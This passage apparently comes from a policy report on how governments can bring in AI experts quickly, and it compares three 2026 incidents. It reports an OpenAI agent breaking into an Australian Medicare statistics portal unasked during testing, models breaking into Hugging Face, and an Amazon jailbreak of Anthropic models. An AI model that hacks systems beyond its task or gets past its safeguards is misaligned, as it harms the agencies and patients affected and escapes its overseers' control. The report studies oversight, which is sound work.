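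A real emergency might have speeded things up. Bingham's experts agreed to drop other work for a few months, while Hogarth was asking people to change careers because of a danger that many still thought remote. More AI researchers might volunteer for a month during a visible crisis, and some companies might give the government access sooner. But many of the best volunteers would work for the company at the centre of the incident or for its rivals, and the government would need to check them for conflicts of interest before showing them that company's secrets.

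On balance the evidence supports both readings, for different abilities. The taskforce gained understanding and judgement within months, which is quick by government standards. It gained access to models more slowly, and only as long as the companies agreed. It never acquired the authority to act, so more than three years later the institute can tell the Prime Minister that a model is dangerous but cannot order anyone to stop running it.

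A government that started today would not need to repeat all of this work. Inspect is free, the institute publishes much of what it learns, and Britain has offered to help. A new team with a few competent people could probably run a standard set of tests on an open-weight model within weeks. To test a closed model, it would still have to ask the company for access, and a small country without a summit to host or a large market to offer might wait longer for an answer than Britain did.

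## Reserves, rosters and hiring exceptions: bringing AI experts into government within days

Britain's AI taskforce took months to hire its first researchers. In an AI incident, officials may need outside experts by the end of the week, and hiring law largely determines whether they can get them. The fullest study of the problem, the Institute for Law & AI's work on surge capacity, covers the United States. The study, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first published in November 2025, identifies three routes that skip the ordinary competition for federal jobs, but even these routinely take three to six months.

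### Three routes into federal service

| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant appointment | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in their job | Anyone | Anyone, for most categories |
| Usual time to hire | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Depends on the agency's internal review | Weeks to months |
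| Who pays | Negotiable between agency and employer | The government, up to about $163,000 a year, or the employer if the expert waives federal pay | The government, on its general pay scale |
| Work allowed | Almost anything except supervising federal staff | Nothing that regular staff already do | Broad, but varies by category |
| Time limit | Two years, renewable once | None, if the work is occasional | 60 days a year for urgent needs, 130 working days for academics |

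The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from other organizations. The lender can keep paying the full salary, or a charitable foundation can cover it, so the government may pay nothing for an expensive specialist. But the Act excludes all for-profit employers, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The exclusion prevents a conflict of interest in which an AI company pays the salary of someone working inside the agency that tests its models. It also rules out the employers of most people who know frontier models well.

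Testers at METR or Redwood Research probably qualify. An agency can't certify a new organisation as eligible until it has a particular person to bring in, and lawyers on both sides then have to agree terms. But certification is permanent and other agencies can generally rely on it, so one routine assignment before a crisis would speed up later ones.

Expert and consultant appointments are open to company staff. Consultants who waive their federal pay may keep drawing a salary from their employer, which the law forbids for most federal employees. But they may not do the work of the agency's regular staff or fill in during a shortage. An agency with no AI team could easily justify hiring an AI consultant, but an agency with five overworked model testers could not hire a sixth this way. Agencies' inspectors general check how these appointments are used. One audit found that the Federal Trade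 Commission had no documented process for finding its unpaid consultants, and such findings make lawyers cautious.

Schedule A is a list of exceptions to normal hiring rules, kept by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. The most useful exception in a crisis covers any "critical hiring need". It requires little paperwork, and new recruits can do the same work as existing staff. In principle an agency could use it within days or a couple of weeks, but each appointment lasts 30 days and the agency can extend it only once, by another 30. Other exceptions cover university teachers and exchange schemes with industry. OPM can add an exception for AI emergencies without asking Congress.

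### Shares and conflicts of interest

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and few people would sell them to spend a month in government. An agency can reduce the problem by hiring recruits as special government employees, a status for people who serve no more than 130 days a year. These employees can keep their outside salary while the government pays them, and some of the ethics rules are looser for them.

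The status does not remove the most important restriction, which makes it a crime for federal employees, including temporary ones, to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. An engineer who owns OpenAI shares would need a waiver from the agency to help decide whether OpenAI must shut down a model. The rule is a good one, and it is less of an obstacle than it may seem because officials can question OpenAI's engineers without hiring them. They need to hire people who understand similar models and have no stake in the decision, and these people are much scarcer.

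Another rule permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology interprets the rule so cautiously that its staff may not return to the same matter at all. A researcher who spends two weeks on an incident could therefore be unable to resume part of their usual work.

### Clearances and citizenship

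If officials suspect that a foreign state is behind an incident, much of the evidence will be classified. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Agencies can grant interim clearances after an initial check of the applicant's forms, but some agencies restrict these so heavily that they are of little use.

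Non-citizens cannot get a clearance, although agencies can sometimes arrange limited access. This excludes a large share of the field, since non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022. Some agencies also reject applicants for past drug use that others would ignore after a few years, which could rule out many candidates.

### One engineer, from 1 March

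Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 thieves copy the weights of a leading AI model. An official at NIST wants help from an engineer who protects models at a rival company. The engineer is a US citizen, owns shares in her employer and has never held a security clearance.

The official rules out the Intergovernmental Personnel Act the same day because the expert's employer is a for-profit company. The agency already has a small team studying stolen models, so the lawyers doubt that she can be hired as a consultant. That leaves the critical need exception in Schedule A. The table assumes that a Secret clearance takes four months from the job offer, and that she needs three weeks to get a badge, a computer and access to files.

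| Step | If everyone hurries | At the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 15 March 2027 | June to September 2027 |
| Badge, computer and accounts | 5 April 2027 | Late June to late September 2027 |
| Secret clearance | 15 July 2027 | October 2027 to January 2028 |
| Top Secret clearance with restricted intelligence | 15 September 2027 | June to September 2028 |

Even in the hurried version, she starts unclassified work five weeks after the theft. Her 60-day appointment ends on 3 June, six weeks before her Secret clearance arrives. The quickest kind of appointment is therefore too short for anyone without a clearance. The agency could move her to another kind, but that would mean more paperwork in the middle of the crisis.

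If a recruit owns shares in an AI company and the crisis involves a theft from one of its competitors, government lawyers would have to decide whether the theft affects the value of her shares. The agency also has to judge whether she is any good, and the Institute for Law & AI found that federal hiring staff often know too little about AI to do this quickly. Some good safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so the usual hiring filters are misleading. Meanwhile, several agencies may be calling the same few people.

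Her employer may be the biggest obstacle. On 2 March its security team is checking whether the same thieves got into its systems, and she is one of the people who can tell. Even a company that would happily lend her in an ordinary week has a strong reason to keep her now. Universities and nonprofits face the same choice, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows a lender to end an assignment at any time.

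### A reserve corps

Most of these steps could happen before a crisis. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, whom the government would vet, clear and train in advance. They would keep their normal jobs and serve as special government employees when called up. If the engineer had joined in 2026, she could have started on 2 March.

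The reserve would hold joint exercises perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside big AI conferences that many members would already attend. Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are prone to confusion over who is in charge because the members have never worked together. Members would have job protection like that of military reservists, and employers could top up their federal pay.

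The reservists themselves would be fairly cheap. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost at least $1 million. At the consultants' pay ceiling of about $625 a day, six days of exercises a year for all 200 would cost $750,000, and calling up 50 of them for 30 working days would cost about $940,000. Adding a permanent office, travel and exercise design might bring the total to several million dollars a year. The US testing centre for AI gets only $10 million a year for all its work, so a reserve would need its own funding.

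Four institutions could run a scheme to bring AI experts into government quickly. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and a new president might drop the scheme. The Department of Energy has many scientists but does not normally respond to emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security does respond to emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies said that they, and probably their colleagues, would be less willing to work for it. NIST understands AI best of the four but has little money and almost no experience of crises.

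Critics of such schemes worry that companies would gain influence over the agencies that oversee them. The Institute for Law & AI replies that reservists would serve briefly and do technical tasks instead of making policy, and it suggests time limits and reports to Congress. Brief service helps, but limiting reservists to technical tasks is less reassuring, because in an AI incident the technical finding may settle the policy. For example, if a reservist concludes that a model escaped because of a customer's mistake and not a flaw in the model, the developer may avoid a shutdown. Two reservists from different employers should reach such findings independently, and the agency should publish their identities once the incident is over.

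Exercises and security clearances don't guarantee that employers will release reservists. Job protection stops a company from sacking someone who goes, but a manager can still plead with them to stay. Job protection would also help little if all the reservists worked at four companies and the incident affected all four. The government could limit the number of reservists from any one employer and recruit some people who have recently left the industry. It could also call up the reserve without warning once a year and count how many members arrive.

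### Standby contracts and a new hiring law

Agencies could also sign contracts with firms before a crisis and pay only for the hours they use. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already buys disaster supplies and services this way. One common type of contract fixes the terms with several firms but leaves the quantity open, and the firms can then compete for each order. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, and each order then takes between a few weeks and two months. To get help within days, an agency would need named people on retainer who already had their clearances and badges.

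Contracts suit companies better than lending staff does, because the companies earn money and keep their employees. Conflict of interest rules for federal employees mostly do not apply to contractors, so hiring is quicker, but the agency has to watch for more conflicts itself. Contractors may gather evidence and give advice, but an official has to make the decisions, so the agency still needs staff who can judge the contractors' work. Some existing contracts let an agency redirect contractor staff to urgent work, so listing those clauses would be an inexpensive first step. "Other transaction" agreements would help less in an AI crisis than they did with vaccines, because they are meant for research and prototypes and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, cannot use them.

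The Institute for Law & AI would also like Congress to create a hiring power for AI emergencies, open to people from any employer and exempt from the usual pay limits. Such a law can be very short. For example, Congress used a short clause to let the State Department appoint up to 25 cyber specialists. Congress could instead open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to AI companies, as it did for the Defense Department through a separate scheme in 2016.

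Congress would have to decide whether agencies could use the new hiring power only in a declared emergency. That restriction would limit abuse, but it would also prevent agencies from recruiting and clearing people beforehand, which is the power's purpose. Limiting how long people serve and what they may do would be a better safeguard. The power would not shorten security checks, so Congress would also need to fund more investigators.

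### Hiring drives since 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told US agencies to hire AI specialists quickly, and by the following summer they had hired more than 200 people. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government then cut staff across its departments. Recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss because they were still on probation. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was promoting shared job adverts and technology recruiting schemes much like those of the Biden years. Experts who saw colleagues hired and then dismissed have good reason to prefer a reserve or a contract, which lets them keep their outside jobs.

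The Trump administration's US Tech Force drew a lot of interest after its launch in December 2025, but hiring and onboarding were slow. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April. By May it had hired about 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, half the goal for the first group.

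Much time passes after the job offer, which is why 200 people had been hired but only 10 were at work. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme for approving cloud software, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave. Tech Force recruits mostly early-career engineers. OPM is pleased with its progress, but the scheme took almost a year to put 500 people in post, so it cannot serve as an emergency measure. The Defense Department has since begun its own version, War Force, to recruit hundreds of engineers with AI and data skills (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*).

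### The US testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the renamed testing centre within NIST, is the agency best placed to supervise outside experts, but it has had trouble keeping its own leaders. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

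ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a tiny division that still had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its test reports. Two former officials said a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear the White House could soften the findings to please the industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more attention and money. Britain also moved its institute closer to the Prime Minister, but the institute still publishes its findings. Informal reporting and unpublished results make it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials have changed a judgement.

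Congress may give the centre more money. In June a House committee unanimously backed a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would have to provide the money through other legislation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, a limit that could cause problems in a crisis.

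The centre also uses companies' expertise. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of AI models' chemistry risks developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such partnerships are a sensible way for a small team to get specialised tests before it needs them. But Scale AI also sells services to AI developers, so the centre needs some chemists of its own to judge whether the test is hard enough.

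### Auditors hired by the companies

The White House is meanwhile relying on experts whom the companies hire. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Axios summed up its terms as "police yourselves" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

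The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By early November, the government had not explained how it would check that they kept their promises. At the time of the signing, it was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

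The auditors could be useful in an emergency because, unlike government recruits, they would already know a company's systems and have access to them. However, they would work for the company, and a company in trouble may not want them to speak freely. The January standards could address this by requiring audit contracts to let auditors brief the government during a serious incident, and by protecting auditors whom a company dismisses for doing so.

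The accord may also make government recruitment harder in the short run. Six rich companies are looking for safety auditors in the same few weeks, and the testing centre or a reserve corps would want most of the same people. Accountancy firms may supply staff to check paperwork, but they have few people who can examine a model.

### Two European reserves

The European Union's AI Act provides for a standing scientific panel of up to 60 experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Members serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI developers, which reduces conflicts of interest but leaves fewer experts to choose from. National governments can also ask panel members for help, and may have to pay for it.

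The panel's main power in an emergency is to send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, either itself or by appointing outside experts, including panel members. If the risk is serious, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026.

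The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which the Cyber Solidarity Act created in 2025, is closer to a set of standby contracts. Private security firms agree in advance to help with serious cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve with €36 million over three years. If a day of an incident responder's time costs €1,500, the budget would buy about 8,000 days a year, equal to about 36 people working full time, which is a modest team for 27 countries. Governments can use unused hours for preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences.

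A national cyber authority sends a request describing the incident and what it has already done, and should get an answer within 48 hours. This is far quicker than any American hiring route, mainly because ENISA has already chosen the firms and agreed the terms. A large attack on several countries at once would be harder to handle, because the firms' private customers would also be asking for help.

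Officials would need both the Reserve and the panel in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The Reserve's firms could trace an AI agent through a hospital's network, but their contracts give them no right to examine the developer's model. The panel's alert can lead to an order to the developer, but its 60 members are part-time advisers who are not on call to clean up a hospital's computers. Two sets of rules would govern who could share the evidence. An exercise with an escaped AI agent would show whether ENISA and the AI Office could pass logs to each other within the first 48 hours.

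## Three AI incidents of 2026: where governments found their expertise

The American reserve corps is still a proposal. When AI incidents reached governments in 2026, officials relied on the expertise of whoever happened to be involved. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after a warning from Amazon. In September an Australian agency learned by email that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites nearly three months earlier. In November a panel of cryptographers assessed a new attack on encryption that Anthropic's AI had found. The incidents can be compared by who knew first, who told the government, who judged the evidence, how long it took, and what the government could do.

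### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Amazon called administration officials that night, according to Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, which quotes Axios. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump soon approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

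The Commerce Department's letter went out at 5.21 on Friday afternoon, less than a day after Amazon's call. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology policy, identifies it as a private "is-informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for an export that the general rules would allow without one. It does not have to consult anyone first or publish the letter.

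The order barred people who were not US nationals, including foreign staff at American companies, from using the two models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let it release Mythos 5 to a restricted group. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

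### Who judged Amazon's report

*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) points out that the government had still not explained the controls when it lifted them. The only publicly known technical evidence is Amazon's report, which very few outsiders had read when the order came.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, had read the report after Anthropic privately asked for her opinion of it. She thought she was probably the only outside expert to have seen it. She found that Amazon's researchers had got the model to find security flaws by asking it the kind of question that defenders ask, and she thought that trying to stop this would mainly make the model worse at defence. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's reaction far out of proportion to the report's findings. Anthropic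 had made a similar case to officials, arguing that the jailbreak was simple, that it worked on other companies' models, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

Moussouris is a credible judge, since she has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and used to work at Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she could judge only the report, not whatever else officials knew.

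David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor's sources were anonymous, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

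Both companies had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was trying to keep its newest product on sale, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also develops its own models. An official choosing between their accounts needed someone independent of both.

A few testers with accounts on several models could have repeated Amazon's requests over a weekend to check Anthropic's claim that other models would do the same thing. They could not have checked the suspicion about a Chinese group, which depended on intelligence they would not have had. If officials had good evidence for that suspicion, a quick order was reasonable even though the jailbreak was simple. They have published none, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a sound emergency decision or a panicky one. Outsiders also cannot rule out that an existing quarrel played a part, because the Pentagon had earlier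 labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The government also had few tests of its own. On 2 June, Trump had signed an order telling the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. They are unlikely to have finished it in the ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. NIST's testing centre could have tried the jailbreak itself, but it is not publicly known whether anybody asked it to. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) gathered expert reactions the day after the letter, and one contributor wanted a regulatory system that would give everyone involved a more stable footing.

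The US government therefore had plenty of power to act but few visible ways to check what it was told. That power was also crude. Because export controls restrict foreigners, an order meant to improve cybersecurity took the models away from cyber defenders in allied countries.

### What the order did to Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute had tested an earlier Mythos model in April, so it was one of the few public bodies that could have checked Amazon's claim quickly. Published accounts of the order describe a ban by nationality and give no sign that officials had the institute in mind. The order still shut the institute out, because the members of a British government team are mostly not US nationals, and within a day Anthropic had switched the models off for everybody.

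By 15 June, Downing Street was asking the White House for a British exemption, according to Ingham (2026) in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. The institute had expertise, methods and a willing supplier, but its access depended on a third party. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) asked whether the country was ready to be cut off from the latest technology. It is unclear whether the institute regained Mythos 5 in the partial release of 26 June or had to wait until July.

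The next interruption, in September, was deliberate. On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to the institute, for the first time. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The request affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Kelly (2026) noted the next day in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies restored access after 17 days. It is not clear whether the White House had also asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1.

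Few people know the current American rules, because the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also calls the result de facto licensing and asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain regained access in October, which suggests that the framework contains no absolute ban, but the administration has reversed itself twice in four months and could do so again during an incident.

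Institutes in other countries have the same problem, usually with less influence in Washington. They can reduce it a little by keeping full records of their tests on earlier models and practising on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident began a week after the US order. Early on Friday 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and testing. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, publishes statistics. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

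Most of what is known about the response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
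| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

Information Age's timeline contains no alarm at Services Australia before OpenAI's email, although the agency has a round-the-clock security centre. The tabled documents mostly concern the response, so they might not show an early alert that somebody dismissed. According to OpenAI, the agent used no account or password and sent its instructions through the site's public reporting interface, which is there to be queried. The break-in may therefore have looked much like ordinary use and triggered no alert.

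The agency did not hear from other parts of government either. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, published a notice about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Five weeks earlier, the Medicare portal had been open to the same kind of agent from the same company. Officials could have asked OpenAI that day whether its agents had touched any Australian systems. The company might not have known yet, but when it found out in August, it would already have had a government's question to answer. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked.

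OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and sent the news to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. The message arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily check and began validating it after the weekend.

OpenAI has conceded that it bungled its response, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). It also apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in October, according to *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (SBS News, 2026).

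### Two kinds of evidence

Services Australia's security team responded fairly well once it had read the email. It told other technology executives on Monday, began securing the site, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from the agency's penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses. The team could check OpenAI's description independently because the agency owned the server and anyone with the right skills could do the test.

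The agency could not check so easily what the agent had done. OpenAI wrote that it had found no sign that the model reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia could compare this with its own server records, if it had kept them for three months. OpenAI's logs recorded the agent's reasoning and its other targets. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that by 24 September the government was saying three more of its systems might be affected. The other agencies would have had little reason to look for a break-in until OpenAI told them where its agent had been.

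Australia has an AI Safety Institute, which might have known what to ask for. It learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, at about the same time as the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Services Australia already knew about the flaw by then. Even a good cybersecurity team could easily treat OpenAI's email as another report of a weak website and miss that the intruder was an AI agent that nobody had told to break in. The contact list for a public inbox should include the people who need to know when an AI system behaves like this.

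Australia accounted for only nine of the 92 days that passed before the Prime Minister's office knew, so faster staff in Canberra could have saved a week at most.

The government could repair the portal without permission, but its influence over OpenAI was mainly political. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Some government staff worried that September that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reported that it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, which helps explain why an incident that apparently did little damage drew such high-level attention.

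### What a reporting law would have changed

Since then the government has set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and said it will introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

If Australia had required companies to report such a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to write to the agency by 15 August at the latest, 26 days sooner than it did. The agency could still have heard as late as 57 days after the break-in, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its own agent had done. To shorten that delay, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, and give somebody the right to check that they do.

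The law would also need to specify where companies must send reports. If a company can meet its duty by emailing a public inbox, the next notice may again wait for a daily check. A single reporting address with someone on call would cost little.

It will be hard to enforce any of this against a foreign company that is running an agent in its own testing environment and may not know the agent has reached Australia. OpenAI has customers there and a reputation to protect, but a smaller developer might have neither.

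### The November findings on encryption

A large quantum computer would break most public-key encryption in use today. NIST has therefore approved replacements, and the two most important, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices that its unreleased Claude models had found. The main result is a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind the two standards.

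A new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It found that the attack would need vastly more computation against the real standards than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The attack matters in theory because it shows that enlarging such systems in one particular way adds less protection than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon and advises organisations to keep switching to the new standards. It also found that other results in the collection support the security of a less efficient type of lattice system.

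Several members of the group had received the results on 16 November, so they had 14 days. The group has 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. CIRG's statement doesn't say who convened the group, how it chose its members or who pays for it. The group may have formed around the people Anthropic first contacted, but that is a guess.

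NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It may have seen the papers earlier, which would help explain how it responded in only three days. Anthropic sent advance copies to government and industry partners when it published a smaller set of cryptographic findings in July, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

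### Why cryptographers could answer in two weeks

Before the review group was formed, NIST had spent nearly a decade running an open competition for the new kind of encryption, in which cryptographers proposed schemes and tried to break each other's. By 2026 they knew the best attacks on each standard and roughly how much computation each would take. The group could therefore judge whether Anthropic's attack was dangerous by estimating the computation it needed and comparing that with a figure the field already accepted.

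Reviewers could also assess the evidence without access to Claude, Anthropic's logs or its staff, because it was a written mathematical argument, and its validity didn't depend on who found it. Computers had already checked the proofs, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, so the reviewers could concentrate on what the results meant. They also used AI models to make the attack as efficient as they could and then estimate its cost. This was a sensible way to look for the worst case, and it's likely to become normal when AI produces findings faster than people can read them.

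Anthropic had also practised coordinating a disclosure in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme still under consideration by NIST, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company consulted outside academics and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's designers, so by November it knew whom to contact and what they would need.

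Once the papers were public, other experts could check the reviewers' conclusions. On 1 December, the security firm Trail of Bits published its own guide, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), which concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based encryption. This check mattered because Anthropic had decided who saw the results first. If it had picked sympathetic reviewers, publication would have revealed this to other cryptographers within days. Outsiders could not check Moussouris's opinion of Amazon's report in this way, however sound it was.

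The government's role was small but appropriate. NIST could confirm, change or add to its standards without any company's consent. CIRG urged it to standardise additional systems based on different mathematics, even if they are slower. If NIST does, the change will take much longer than its assessment did, because replacing encryption across banks, phones and government networks takes years.

### Comparing the three

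| | US order | Medicare breach | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | Amazon | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic |
| Who told the government | Amazon, by phone, on 11 June | OpenAI, by email, on 10 September | Not public |
| Who judged the evidence | Not public | Services Australia, for the portal only | CIRG, then NIST |
| Time from notice to judgement | Less than a day | Five days | 14 days for CIRG |
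| What the government could do | Cut off foreign users | Repair the portal | Keep, change or add standards |

The encryption review took the longest of the three, counting from when the experts had the material. It went well because the experts finished before the public heard about it and before any official had to make a decision. In June, the decision came within a day, and the argument about the evidence followed.

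Most of all, Services Australia lacked early notice. Its competent security staff confirmed the flaw promptly, but they started 83 days late, and the records that would have explained the agent's behaviour belonged to the company that had caused the breach. The US government had the earliest notice and a large community of security researchers within reach, many of them in Washington. But apparently only one outsider had read Amazon's report when the order came, so the wider community couldn't help with it.

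The panel was only part of the reason for the smooth result in November. Encryption was the easiest of the three cases, because nobody had been harmed, no attacker was at work, and Anthropic could choose the date. Anthropic also gained prestige from publishing, whereas OpenAI had to report an embarrassing failure. Companies will probably keep reporting flattering news promptly and embarrassing news slowly, so a government that relies on their goodwill will tend to hear late about the incidents it most needs to know about.

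CIRG's members noticed a version of this problem and asked AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Without this information, outsiders see only the attacks a company chooses to publish, and cannot tell a system that survived a determined search from one that nobody has examined. An AI safety institute reading a company's list of incidents has the same difficulty.

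The record is thinnest on the American order. The government could settle most of the doubt by naming the office that examined the jailbreak and saying when it did so, and neither fact would help an attacker. For Australia, it would be useful to know how much of its log data OpenAI handed over and what happened to the three other systems. The record of the encryption case does not include who set up the review group or when NIST received the papers, and another government would need both facts to copy the arrangement.

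Outsiders can't assess a related case at all. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI urged a faster move to the new encryption. According to The Record, British officials said this urgency came from separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. Keeping those discoveries secret is reasonable if they would help attackers. But a handful of officials and company researchers must then do without the public scrutiny that made the lattice review easy to trust, and officials will have to judge the companies' account with the cryptographers they already employ.

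## Which pandemic mechanisms would work in a fast-moving AI incident

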